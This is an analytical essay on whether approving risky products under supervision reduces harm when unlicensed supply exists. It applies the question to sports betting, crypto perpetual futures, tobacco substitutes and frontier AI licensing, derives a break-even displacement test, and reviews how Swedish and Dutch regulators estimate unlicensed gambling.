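# The "It Will Happen Anyway, Better Under Oversight" Argument in AI Licensing

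## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

When a regulator has to decide whether to allow a risky product, the product's supporters often argue that people will get it anyway from unsupervised suppliers, so the regulator would do better to approve a version it can watch. Campaigners have argued this way about gambling, drugs and e-cigarettes, a financial regulator has done so about crypto trading, and commentators now apply the same reasoning to the release of the most capable AI models. Anyone who makes this argument is claiming that approval would result in less harm than refusal, which can be true of some products but not others.

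Supporters point to bans that failed, such as a 1992 federal law that kept most American states from legalising sports betting. Under that law, Nevada's legal bookmakers took less than 4 percent of the money Americans bet on sports, according to industry estimates reported in *Legalizing Sports Betting in the United States* (Minton, 2018). Supporters add that nobody can supervise hidden activity, which is why some senior American police officers wanted to move betting into a regulated market.

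### Licences, and what one would mean for an AI model

A licence is official, conditional permission that anyone needs before they can lawfully offer a product. Some regulators let a firm start selling once it has certified that its product follows the rules, while others examine the product first. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets in the United States, uses both procedures. In a policy statement on perpetual contracts (bets on a price, with no expiry date), the CFTC (2026) judged case-by-case review before listing to be the appropriate route for contracts on most assets other than crypto. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the CFTC reasoned that these contracts raised hard questions about customer protection and manipulation, and that letting exchanges certify their own products carried too much risk.

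If AI models needed approval before release, a developer could not offer a trained model to the public until a government body, or testers working for it, had examined and approved the model. The body could refuse approval or attach conditions, such as which customers get access first, what safeguards the developer must run and which incidents the developer must report.

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but most American proposals since then have asked for less. A House draft of June 2026 would require developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. No agency could veto the release, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would let the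 government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argued that the United States already had licensing in practice, since the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's models in June and given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

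A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. Legislators prefer a fixed threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, is evidently meant to set it at 10^26 computing operations used in training, though the printed text has lost the exponent and gives the threshold as 260. An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, so anyone who has them can use the model without the developer.

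Finally, outside supply is the same or a similar product offered by unlicensed, illegal or foreign suppliers beyond the regulator's reach. For a betting regulator that means illegal bookmakers, and for the CFTC it means offshore exchanges. For an American AI regulator it mostly means Chinese open-weight models. Developers who want a model they can download and modify increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

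### The argument in betting, crypto and AI

Adam Silver, commissioner of the National Basketball Association, argued for legal sports betting in a *New York Times* op-ed in November 2014, less than four years before the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban. He called illegal betting "a thriving underground business" (GBH, 2014), put it at an estimated $400 billion a year (Fortune, 2014), and wanted to bring betting "into the sunlight where it can be appropriately monitored and regulated". The figure is uncertain. According to Minton, a national commission had earlier put illegal sports betting at anywhere from $80 billion to $380 billion. Silver's conditions for legalization, reprinted in Sports Illustrated's *Commissioner Adam Silver argues for legalization of sports betting* (2014), included monitoring of unusual movements in betting lines, a licensing protocol for operators, age checks,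 technology to block bets from places where betting is illegal, and ways to exclude people with gambling problems. Front Office Sports' *Adam Silver Stands By Sports Betting Legalization Despite Challenges* reported that he held the same view a decade later, when legal betting was widespread.

In crypto, the regulator itself made the argument. On 29 May 2026 the CFTC approved the first true bitcoin perpetual contract on an American exchange. Until then, such contracts had existed almost entirely offshore, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Crypto-Linked Perpetual Futures Coming Soon, CFTC Chair Says* (2026). The commission's chairman, Selig, defended the approval the same day in *What American Crypto Asset Perpetuals Mean For The Future Of Crypto* (2026), writing, "The question was never whether crypto asset perpetual contracts would exist". In his view, the open question was whether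 they would exist under American oversight. He argued that oversight could limit excessive leverage (trading with borrowed money), while refusal had pushed that risk to unregulated venues. Terry Duffy, who runs the futures exchange company CME Group, opposed the approval, according to *CFTC’s Selig Pledges ‘Responsible’ Regulation of Perps* (Basar, 2026).

*America should not imprison frontier AI*, an editorial in The Economist in July 2026, applied the argument to frontier AI. It estimated that China's best models were only months behind America's and that most of them were open-weight. One, GLM 5.2, already matched the best of the previous American generation. Chinese labs might need longer to catch up with Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, but the extra time would be "months, or a year at most". The editorial concluded that a permanent block was unworkable and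 that the government should formalise the process it had already begun, in which it evaluates each model and then lets the developer release it in stages, starting with trusted institutions.

### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument looks like this:

1. The activity continues if the regulator refuses approval.
2. Approval draws users away from outside supply.
3. The supervised version does less harm per use than outside supply does.
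4. Approval adds little new use.
5. The regulator can hold the licensee to its conditions.

The conclusion is that approval results in less total harm than refusal. Each premise holds to some degree, and a strong premise can make up for a weak one, within limits. If a premise is too weak, the conclusion fails however strong the others are.

Testing the claim that the activity will continue means asking how much of it would survive a refusal, and for how long. If none would survive, approval has nothing to replace, and all the harm that the licensed product does is new. Timing also matters. If Chinese labs need a year to match Mythos, as The Economist estimates, a refusal keeps that capability off the open market for a year, and "it will happen anyway" becomes true only afterwards. The editorial's conclusion allows for this by ruling out only a permanent block, though people who repeat the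 argument are often less careful.

The next test is whether users of outside supply switch to the licensed market, since they have reasons for their current choice. A bettor may stay with an illegal bookmaker who gives credit. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open-weight models win customers largely on price. A company that chose one because it was cheap and easy to modify gains nothing when regulators approve an expensive American model that it can only rent. If few users switch, the outside market stays the same size and the licensed market exists alongside it.

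Harm per use is the average damage that one unit of use does to the user and to others. The question is how much supervision lowers it. Silver's list of conditions gives reasons to expect a reduction in harm per use from betting, but does not measure it. For AI, the Manhattan Institute cites tests in which users could persuade Chinese models to ignore their safety rules far more easily than American ones. This favours the American models only if the models compared have similar ability. A stronger model that refuses most dangerous requests could still do more damage through the few it fulfils than a weak model that fulfils them all.

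Another quantity to measure is added use, meaning use of the licensed product that would never have happened without approval. Suppose 100 people bet with illegal bookmakers, each suffering one unit of harm, and licensed betting would halve the harm per person. If all 100 switch and nobody else starts, total harm falls from 100 to 50. If another 150 people take up betting because it is now legal and on their phones, total harm rises to 125, even though every illegal bettor has moved to a safer product. A break-even formula gives the exact amount of added use that would cancel out a given gain in safety. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court that Minton quotes, found that Congress feared a similar effect in 1992, when lawmakers worried that state sponsorship would give gambling "a label of legitimacy" and so make it more appealing.

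In the op-ed, Selig complains both that trading went offshore and that the lack of a domestic market "effectively barred" American participants from trading at all. These complaints are in tension. To the extent that Americans were barred, those who now trade perpetuals on a licensed exchange are new users, not people whom approval moved off an unregulated platform. Some Americans no doubt got around the bar, but Selig doesn't estimate how many, and the case for approval as a way to reduce harm depends heavily on that number.

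The last question is whether the regulator can detect and act on breaches of a licence's conditions. If it can't, the supposedly safer product tends to become as harmful as outside supply, but with official approval. For AI models, enforcement depends largely on how the model is released. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it when a regulator insists. With an open-weight model this is impossible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that nobody can revoke or update weights after release, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The companies that signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restrictions on such models, concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control. A regulator can still test an open-weight model and refuse it, but any condition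 on the model itself has to be met before release, because afterwards nobody could carry out an order to change or withdraw it.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that approval is better than outright refusal. Although Selig's wording makes those two look like the only choices, a regulator can usually also delay, approve a product for a few customers first, or pursue outside suppliers harder. Approval has to be compared with each of these options separately.

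### Arguments that sound the same

Sellers often excuse a sale by saying, "If I don't, someone else will." They are asking whether their own restraint would make any difference, and usually whether anyone can blame them. A regulator has a different problem, because it can restrain many sellers at once. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company objected that the capability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Next Web reported. GPT-5.5's availability did little to show that a general refusal would fail, because OpenAI is also an American company and the government could have restricted its model too. Anthropic's objection may still be a fair complaint about unequal treatment. The seller's excuse also contains no claim about oversight, and would serve equally well for an unsupervised product.

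Other people defend a product because they think the public, or some part of it, is entitled to have it. When journalists asked Greg Brockman of OpenAI in July 2026 about a possible ban on Chinese models, he answered that "we really believe in access" (Fortune, 2026). Minton's case for legal betting includes a related claim, that the voters of each state should decide such matters for themselves. These positions may be right, but evidence about displacement doesn't bear on them. One way to tell them apart from the oversight argument is to imagine that all outside supply vanished tomorrow. Someone who believes in a right to bet would still want betting to be legal, but someone who wanted it legal only because illegal betting was worse would have no reason left. The first person would also see a new bettor as someone exercising a freedom, while the second would count any harm to that bettor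 against legalization.

The claim that a country must not fall behind a rival causes the most confusion, because the rival and the outside supplier are often the same firm. Selig writes in a single op-ed about both supervising risky contracts and making America "the crypto capital of the world", and Bloomberg Government reported him saying that the country needed to recapture trading that had moved to Asia, Europe and the Bahamas. The signatories of the Nvidia letter warn that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas. This argument concerns where the industry is located and who leads it. By that measure, a large new domestic market is a success even if every customer in it is new. The argument can also count against strict conditions, since a lightly supervised exchange may win back more business than a tightly supervised one.

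Rivalry is not always a reason for approval. In its July 2026 position on open weights, Anthropic called for keeping powerful chips out of authoritarian hands, a restriction meant to slow a rival. It also called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Someone could accept either demand and reject the other, and evidence on the five premises would help assess only the demand for testing.

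## Working out the break-even point

The break-even formula starts from an identity that the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter published in 2001. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter of an American report on tobacco, gives it as:

total harm = harm per use × intensity per user × prevalence

Total use is the number of people who use the product (prevalence) times how much each of them uses (intensity), and total harm is total use times average harm per use. A public health working group quoted in Marlatt's *Harm Reduction Come As You Are* described total harm this way and observed that drug policy had concentrated on the amount of use. MacCoun's *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) matches a strategy to each of the three terms: discouraging people from using the product, persuading users to use less, and making each use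 less damaging.

A regulator can't change one term and assume the others will stay the same. According to the Institute of Medicine, if people think a product has become safer, some may start using it who otherwise wouldn't have, some users who would have quit may continue, and some former users may relapse. Existing users may also use more. If a product becomes half as harmful per use but is used twice as much, the total harm is unchanged.

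Phillips (2009), who advocates replacing cigarettes with low-risk nicotine, treats the extra use as an ordinary economic response in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching*. Phillips points out that a cure for lung cancer would also lead more people to smoke, and that a rule against any increase in use would forbid condoms and lifeguards. It seems right that added use alone doesn't show that approval was a mistake, and research on safety devices mostly finds that riskier behaviour cancels only part of the gain. A regulator still needs to know how much added use is too much.

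### Deriving the test

Let O be the use of outside supply ("outside use") if the regulator refuses, R the outside use that remains if it approves, and L the use of the licensed product. Each unit of outside use does harm h, and each unit of licensed use does harm k.

Harm after refusal = O × h

Harm after approval = R × h + L × k

Approval does less harm when R × h + L × k is smaller than O × h. Moving the outside terms to one side gives L × k < (O − R) × h, and dividing by L × h gives the test:

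k / h < (O − R) / L

The left side is the harm ratio, which is harm per use of the licensed product divided by harm per use of outside supply. The right side is the displacement share, which is displaced use (O − R, the licensed use that would otherwise have gone to outside supply) divided by all licensed use. So approval lowers total harm only if the displacement share is greater than the harm ratio.

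In the betting example, the 100 illegal bettors all moved to licensed betting and 150 new bettors joined them, so the displacement share was 100/250, or 40 percent. Total harm rose. Because licensed betting was half as harmful as illegal betting, harm would have fallen only if the share had been above 50 percent.

Phillips gives the same test in a form that is sometimes easier to use. If x is the harm ratio, (1 − x)/x added users cancel the gain from one person who switches. That is 19 added users for a product 5 percent as harmful as cigarettes, 99 for one that is 1 percent as harmful, and only one for a product that is half as harmful.

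However, counting people instead of units of use can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a man who placed ten bets a month with an illegal bookmaker moves to a licensed app and places thirty. Counting people would show full displacement, but only ten of his thirty licensed bets replace illegal ones, so his displacement share is a third. If each licensed bet is half as harmful as an illegal one, he now suffers 50 percent more harm than before.

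### Two markets with the same channelisation rate

To see whether licensing has worked, regulators may look at the channelisation rate, the share of all market activity that takes place with licensed suppliers. The two invented markets below have the same rate.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside use after refusal | 100 | 100 |
| Outside use after approval | 60 | 20 |
| Licensed use | 300 | 100 |
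| Channelisation rate | 83% | 83% |
| Displaced use | 40 | 80 |
| Added use | 260 | 20 |
| Displacement share | 13% | 80% |
| Total harm if licensed use is half as harmful | 210 | 70 |

In Market A, approval reduces total harm only if the licensed product is less than 13 percent as harmful per use as the outside one. In Market B, the threshold is 80 percent. A product that halves the harm per use would more than double total harm in A and cut it by 30 percent in B.

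The channelisation rate can't distinguish the two markets because it depends only on the ratio of outside to licensed use after approval, which is one to five in both. The displacement share also depends on how large the outside market would have been without approval, which is not the same as its size on the day before the decision. If outside use in Market A would have fallen to 70 anyway, approval displaced only 10 units, and the threshold falls from 13 percent to about 3 percent.

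Averages are also misleading because some use is much more harmful than other use. Caulkins and Reuter (1997), in *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, found that emergency-room reports involving cocaine had risen dramatically while the number of people who reported using it was falling. In a 1991 survey, fewer than 4 percent of people who had used cocaine in the past year had sought emergency help for their drug use. A licensed product that attracts mostly casual users therefore leaves much of the harm in place. Suppose the 40 units that leave the outside market in A were only half as harmful as the average unit there. Their leaving removes 20 units of harm instead of 40, and the licensed product must now be less than 7 percent as harmful as average outside use. The h in the formula should be the harm of the use that approval displaces.

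### A break-even point for snus

*Assessment of Swedish snus for tobacco harm reduction* (Gartner, Hall and colleagues, 2007) used real health data to work out a break-even point. Snus is a moist tobacco that users hold in the mouth, and Australia had banned its sale in 1991. The researchers used life tables for Australians aged 35 and over to estimate how many years of healthy life people lose with each pattern of tobacco use, compared with never using tobacco.

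A man who is smoking at 35 and continues loses 5.02 years. A man of the same age who uses snus and has never smoked loses 0.28, a harm ratio of under 6 percent. Using snus instead of smoking therefore saves a man 4.74 years. That gain is cancelled out if about 17 men who would otherwise have avoided tobacco use snus and lose 0.28 years each, so approving snus would break even at a displacement share of roughly one in 18. For women, it took 20 added users to cancel out the gain.

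Smokers who would otherwise have quit need a separate calculation. They count as added use, even though they already buy tobacco, because without snus they would soon have used nothing. Gartner and colleagues again found that 17 such men, or 21 such women, would have to take up snus to offset one smoker who switched and would never have quit. These results apply to smokers aged 35. The table of healthy years lost implies a smaller margin at 50. A man that age saves 3.54 healthy years by switching instead of continuing to smoke and loses 0.37 by switching instead of quitting, so about ten men who would have quit offset one who would not.

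The margin is still wide, though it depends on an expert panel's estimates of the risk of snus and leaves out the possibility that new snus users go on to smoke. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* gives a more extreme calculation. If 20 percent of adults smoke, the burden is 20 percent × 100 percent, or 0.2. If every adult instead used inhaled nicotine with a tenth of the risk, the burden would halve to 0.1, even though four in five of those users would be new. Few products offer a safety gain that large, which is a reason to be careful about applying conclusions from nicotine to other products.

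### The same quantities in tobacco law

Congress wrote these considerations into American tobacco law in 2009. Under the U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products*, a company that wants to market a product as less harmful must show that the product will benefit the health of the population as a whole. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must consider the product's relative risk, whether users who would have quit will switch to it instead, and whether non-users will start. For new tobacco products generally, the U.S. Code's *Application for review of certain tobacco products* (2012) also requires a judgment about the whole population, including how many users will stop and how many non-users will start. Neither provision sets a numerical threshold.

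In January 2025 the FDA authorised 20 ZYN nicotine pouch products under the general provision. It found that they contained much lower levels of harmful substances than cigarettes, and that a substantial proportion of adult tobacco users in a study had switched to them completely. Complete switching matters because a smoker who adds pouches without smoking less displaces no cigarettes. On added use, the agency noted that 1.8 percent of middle and high school students in a 2024 survey currently used nicotine pouches.

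Four years earlier, the same kind of weighing had led the FDA to reject flavoured e-cigarette liquids with names like "Rainbow Road". The agency said such flavours attract young people, and it had found no evidence that they helped adult smokers, according to SCOTUSblog. In the test's terms, it expected added use and saw no sign of extra displacement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal in April 2025, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*.

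### Benefits to users

The calculation so far counts only harm, but people use most products because they benefit from them. In Market A, with a licensed product that is half as harmful, approval raises total harm from 100 to 210 and total use from 100 to 360, an increase of 110 units of harm and 260 units of use. If each unit of use brings its user a benefit worth more than 110/260, or about 0.42, units of harm, the added benefit outweighs the added harm, even though approval fails the harm test. Once the benefit is above 0.5, each added unit of licensed use does more good than harm, so it no longer makes sense to count added use against approval.

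This assumes that outside use is just as beneficial. A company that switches from a Chinese AI model to an equally useful American one gains no new benefit. For users who switch, supporters of approval should therefore count any improvement over the old product, not the full value of the licensed one.

Analysts disagree about whether to count users' benefits. Caulkins and Reuter note that a strict utilitarian would count the benefits of taking drugs, and so might regard the fall in casual drug use after 1980 as a failure. They think most people would leave such benefits out. Phillips would include them, arguing that anyone who avoided cigarettes but chooses low-risk nicotine must have judged that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This argument is less convincing when the product is addictive or harms other people. Ignoring the benefits of a general-purpose AI model would be hard to defend,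 though, since people use it for ordinary work.

### Delay

The test also assumes that outside supply already exists. Suppose instead that an outside version will arrive in six months. From then on, as in Market B with a licensed product half as harmful, refusal means 100 units of harm a month and approval means 70.

If the regulator approves the product at once, and licensed use is 100 units a month from the start, the product does 50 units of harm a month for six months, or 300 in total, without displacing anything. After the outside version arrives, approval reduces total harm by 30 units a month, so making up for the early harm takes ten more months. Over the full sixteen months, licensed use totals 1,600 units, and 800 of those displace use of the outside version. The displacement share is therefore 50 percent, which equals the harm ratio, as it should at break-even.

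Alternatively, the regulator could refuse for six months and approve when the outside version appears, which avoids the 300 units of harm and keeps the later savings. Users would forgo the benefit in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile if the benefit is 0.4 per unit of use (240 forgone) but not if it is 0.6 (360 forgone). Waiting is also less attractive if customers who begin with an outside supplier are hard to win back. For Mythos, The Economist put this waiting period at up to a year, and an error of a few months would change the totals considerably.

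When the outside product is already on sale, delay increases harm instead. In Market B, each month without approval adds 30 units of harm. Phillips made a similar point about smokers. Assuming that the substitute carries about 1 percent of the mortality risk of smoking, he estimated that one more month of cigarettes is more dangerous for the average smoker than switching today and using the substitute for life.

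### Rare catastrophes

Average harm per use is a poor guide to a disaster that might happen once or never, so it is easier to work with probabilities. Suppose the outside source has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the licensed source has a 1 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of getting through the year safely is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97 percent. Approval has raised the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to almost 3, even though the licensed source is half as likely to cause one as the outside source.

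Approval can still lower the total risk if it makes the outside source less dangerous. Here it would have to cut that source's risk from 2 percent to about 1 percent. This is quite possible if catastrophes result from accidents that any user might cause. With 80 percent of outside use gone, as in Market B, the outside risk might fall to 0.4 percent and the combined risk to 1.4 percent. But if catastrophes result from a few people who chose the outside product because nobody was watching, those people will be the last to switch, and the outside risk will stay close to 2 percent however many ordinary customers leave.

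The assumption of independence may also be wrong. An attacker who would have succeeded with the outside product adds no risk by using the licensed one. The added risk comes from people who couldn't or wouldn't have carried out an attack with what was already available.

The Institute of Medicine was considering slower damage when it warned that a failed attempt at harm reduction can have lasting and widespread effects. Methadone, for example, might have turned out to increase heroin use, which nobody could easily have predicted or reversed. The institute suggested requiring a higher standard of proof for such policies and introducing them one step at a time under close monitoring. Monitoring helps against a sudden catastrophe only if there are smaller warnings first.

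### What the formula leaves out

Approval can reduce total harm and still shift some of it onto other people. In Market A, a licensed product that is 10 percent as harmful as the outside one lowers total harm from 100 to 90, so approval passes. The use that moved to the licensed product now does 4 units of harm instead of 40, but added use does 26 units, much of which may fall on people who would otherwise never have used the product. If all 26 units fall on children, and the regulator gives harm to children twice the weight, the weighted total is 116 and approval fails. According to the Institute of Medicine, society typically gives more consideration to children, but the regulator must still choose how much more to give.

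The formula also needs a single unit of harm, and for many products there isn't one. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that nobody can report one overall figure for drug-related harm, asking what common unit could cover both battered children and burglaries. The Institute of Medicine adds that quantitative studies may have set some harms at zero because nobody had the data to estimate them. Gartner and colleagues could use years of healthy life because tobacco's harm is mostly to health. A regulator who has to compare gambling debts with suicides, or fraud with a cyberattack on a hospital, will probably do better to run the test separately for each kind of harm and see whether the results match.

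Licensing also raises the question of whether the state should endorse the activity at all. The Institute of Medicine classed needle exchanges and condoms for teenagers as symbolic approval of the behaviour concerned, but not methadone or seat belts. If official approval makes an activity more attractive, the effect is already in the formula as added use. But Caulkins and Reuter describe some people who would think drug use bad even if it carried no risk to anyone. No displacement share would change their minds. The FDA seems to have been alert to worries about endorsement when it let ZYN onto the market, since it stressed in its announcement that the pouches were neither safe nor "FDA approved".

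## Measuring the activity that escapes the licence

The break-even test depends on the size of the outside market, both as it is and as it would be without approval. Unlicensed suppliers rarely publish accounts, so a regulator has to estimate it. European online gambling shows how regulators do this. Sweden is the best example because its regulator explains its methods in detail and its critics publish rival figures.

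Sweden opened online casino games and betting to licensed private companies in 2019. Before that, licensed companies had well under half of the competitive market, the part open to private firms (Spelinspektionen, the Swedish Gambling Authority, *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025*, 2026). The goal was a channelisation rate of at least 90 percent within two years (Swedish Gambling Authority slides, 2023). Sweden calculates the rate from net turnover, which is what players stake minus what they win back.

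Official estimates put the rate at 86 percent for 2023, 85 percent for 2024 and 84 percent for 2025. Sweden has therefore missed its target, though the rate is still far above where it started. Some of that rise happened without players switching companies, since a company that had served Swedes without a licence could apply for one and keep its customers.

### Asking players

A polling firm surveyed 6,744 adults in early 2026 for the 2025 estimate. It asked those who gambled where they last played and how much they staked. People remember their latest session better than a whole year of gambling, but the answers don't show how often they play.

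Most of the errors in such a survey make the licensed share look too high. Some people won't admit to using an unlicensed site. The survey left out under-18s, who can easily get onto unlicensed sites because few of those sites verify age. Spelinspektionen also dropped the top 1 percent of stakes in each part of the market to remove typing mistakes, which probably excluded some heavy gamblers too.

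Surveys can overstate unlicensed gambling when players don't know whether a site is licensed. Only about 30 percent of people can tell whether a gambling company has a Swedish licence, according to the Swedish Gambling Authority's *Allmänheten om spel 2025* (2026). A 2023 survey by BOS, the trade association for licensed online gambling companies, counted "I don't know" as unlicensed play. Leaving those answers out raises many of the survey's channelisation figures by around ten percentage points, according to the authority's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025). The authority asks players to name the site instead, and has found that people who were unsure had usually played on a licensed one.

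### Counting visits

The second method uses web traffic. By April 2026 Spelinspektionen had listed 2,186 unlicensed sites, using its own bans and investigations and tips from the public. It obtains estimates of how many visits each site gets from Sweden, calculates how much licensed companies earn per visit to their websites, and assumes that unlicensed sites earn the same amount per visit.

Any site missing from the list makes the licensed share look too high. Counting only visits makes it look too low, because that misses apps. Apps bring in 38 percent of licensed companies' turnover, and unlicensed companies mostly can't get into the app stores. In 2025, licensed sites had 73 percent of visits but an estimated 78 percent of turnover.

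The assumption about earnings per visit matters more than either of these. ATG, a horse-racing and betting company with a Swedish licence, assumes that an unlicensed visit brings in 10 to 20 times as much as a licensed one. The Swedish Gambling Authority objects that ATG doesn't explain this figure, and says its own experience doesn't support it. But the assumption that both kinds of visit earn the same is also a guess, and the authority's 2024 survey found that people on unlicensed sites gambled for more money. If they also spend more per visit, the 78 percent estimate is too high.

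The regulator must also decide what counts as gambling. On skin-betting sites, players stake virtual items from video games. These sites received 42 percent of unlicensed visits in 2025, but Spelinspektionen excludes them from its main figures because many visitors come to trade items or read news. Including them would cut the licensed share of visits from 73 to 61 percent.

### Modelling the market

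Analysts can also model the whole market from the available data and fill the gaps with assumptions. The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, estimates the money in its market by combining Google search data with figures from licensed operators and information about known illegal ones. Such an estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how much the analyst assumes each search or customer is worth to an illegal site.

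A model's estimates can change a lot. H2 Gambling Capital, a British firm that several regulators have hired, cut its estimate of Sweden's channelisation rate from 91 to 72 percent, according to BOS, whose account appears in SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025). For every 100 kronor going to licensed companies, the first figure implies about 10 going elsewhere and the second about 39, roughly four times as much. A revision that big within a few years is more likely to reflect new assumptions or data than a change in players' behaviour.

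The Swedish Gambling Authority's *Public control of the gambling market* explains that the authority used H2's data for its 2023 estimate and stopped using it the next year. The authority also gave up on turnover data from gambling software suppliers, which covered too little of the market. It has not used payment records, partly because intermediaries obscure where the money goes.

### What the Swedish figures can support

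The official rate for 2025 is the average of the survey's 89 percent and the traffic estimate's 78 percent. The gap is easier to appreciate in money. Licensed companies in the competitive market had a net turnover of SEK 18.7 billion in 2025, which gives these amounts for the unlicensed market:

| Estimate for 2025 | Channelisation rate | Implied unlicensed turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 89% | SEK 2.3 billion |
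| Official average | 84% | SEK 3.6 billion |
| Web traffic | 78% | SEK 5.3 billion |
| ATG, high and low | 84% and 72% | SEK 3.6 and 7.3 billion |

SBC News' *Sweden's black market battle slowly being won, says racing operator* (2026) reports ATG's estimated range of rates for the last quarter of 2025. The top of that range equals the official average, but this is weak confirmation because ATG and the regulator, which both count web visits, disagree by a factor of at least ten about what an unlicensed visit is worth. Their totals can be similar only because other parts of their calculations also differ, such as which sites they include.

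The figures also cannot establish a trend. ATG estimates that channelisation rose in 2025, from 69–82 percent to 72–84 percent, while the Swedish Gambling Authority estimates that it fell by one percentage point. For 2024, the authority gave uncertainty intervals of 79 to 95 percent for the survey and 72 to 89 percent for traffic. A one-point change means very little when the intervals are that wide, particularly as the authority changed its method between 2023 and 2024.

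The estimates do show that betting takes place mostly on licensed sites and that much more online casino play goes to unlicensed ones. For 2024, the two methods put the licensed share at 92 and 96 percent for betting, and at 82 and 72 percent for casino games. The official casino figure for 2025, an average of the two methods, was 81 percent, apparently an improvement on the 77 percent that the same averaging gives for 2024. But the traffic estimate for casinos fell from 72 to 68 percent. The average rose only because the survey estimate jumped from 82 to 93 percent, in a year when a different polling firm ran the survey and found just 220 casino players. A regulator deciding about online casinos would do better to ignore the average and find out why the two methods are now 25 points apart.

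### Players and money

The licensed share of the market is usually higher when measured by players than by money. In Sweden in 2024, 96 percent of players in the competitive market used licensed companies, but 88 percent of the money went to them, according to the survey. In 2019, the first year of licensing, 3 percent of online gamblers said they had used an unlicensed site and another 17 percent didn't know whether they had, while unlicensed companies took an estimated 15 percent of the revenue.

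The difference is much larger in the Netherlands. The Kansspelautoriteit uses a consumer panel to count players and its search-based model to count money. It estimated that in the second half of 2024 roughly nine in ten players used only legal sites, but those sites received only about half of the money. Both can be true if the remaining tenth spend about nine times as much per person as the others. For a regulator worried about addiction or large losses, the money is the better guide, because harm is likely to be concentrated among the people who spend the most. The figure for players still helps show whether ordinary customers have any reason to leave the licensed market.

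Dutch rules on deposits show why both counts are necessary. Since October 2024, licensed companies have had to check that a customer can afford to deposit more than €700 net a month before accepting the money, with a lower limit for young adults. The regulator reported that average losses per licensed account fell afterwards. They would fall if heavy gamblers cut back, but also if they took the rest of their money to illegal sites. Data from licensed accounts can't show which happened, and a count of players would miss anyone who kept a licensed account and also opened an illegal one.

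### Why players leave

When the survey for 2024 asked Swedes why they used unlicensed gambling sites, 35 percent mentioned better chances of winning, 23 percent had blocked themselves from licensed sites, and 21 percent wanted better bonuses. In the survey for 2025 these figures were 11, 13 and 9 percent, and the most common answer, at 23 percent, was no particular reason. It would be unwise to design a policy around the ranking, because the question got only 71 answers in the first survey and 53 in the second. The 13 percent who had blocked themselves in 2025 were about seven people.

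The evidence on self-exclusion is better. Spelpaus.se is a national register that lets people bar themselves from all licensed gambling that requires registration, and just over 120,000 people were on it at the start of 2025. The Swedish Gambling Authority's (2025) study of unlicensed online gambling describes a survey in which 41 percent of self-excluded respondents had gambled while excluded. Of those, 37 percent had used unlicensed sites, which is about 15 percent of all self-excluded respondents. The register seems to stop most people on it from gambling, but a minority use unlicensed sites, where it doesn't apply.

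Some players leave the licensed market because licensed bookmakers restrict the stakes of skilled bettors who cost them money. The authority knows of only one licensed betting company that doesn't do this. It believes that very few people have run out of licensed places to bet for this reason, but that those people bet large amounts. Loosening consumer protection rules would not bring them back.

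### Do strict conditions drive players out?

BOS says they do. Swedish companies may offer a bonus only when a customer signs up. BOS's secretary general, Gustaf Hoffstedt, has warned that channelisation will keep disappointing unless the government reviews that rule. According to Focus Gaming News' *Study suggests Denmark's gambling regulations are more successful than Sweden's*, a study BOS published comparing the two countries argued that blocking sites and payments can't solve the problem while bonus rules remain so rigid. The dispute has since moved to customer protection. Spelinspektionen now wants to replace guidance on companies' duty of care with binding requirements, and BOS complains that the regulator hasn't asked how the accumulated friction affects players, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Sweden's Trade Body Tells the Regulator to Rethink Its Safer Gambling Rules*.

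The mechanism is real, and the Swedish Gambling Authority accepts that strong consumer protection may lower channelisation, but the size of the effect is unclear. Sweden's estimated rate has stayed at around 85 percent since 2019, even though the government added new checks on heavy players in 2023. There is no sign of a mass departure, but a loss of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison with Denmark doesn't settle the matter either, because the countries differ in more than their bonus rules. The licensed companies interviewed for the study described the Swedish regulator as punitive and the Danish one as open to dialogue.

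Strict rules may reduce harm even if they drive some players to unlicensed sites. Suppose that out of 100 units of gambling, 84 are licensed and do half a unit of harm each, while the other 16 are unlicensed and do one unit each. Total harm is 58. A new rule lowers the harm of licensed gambling to 0.4 per unit but pushes 6 units onto unlicensed sites. Channelisation falls from 84 to 78 percent, but total harm falls to about 53. Total harm would rise only if the rule pushed out more than 14 units.

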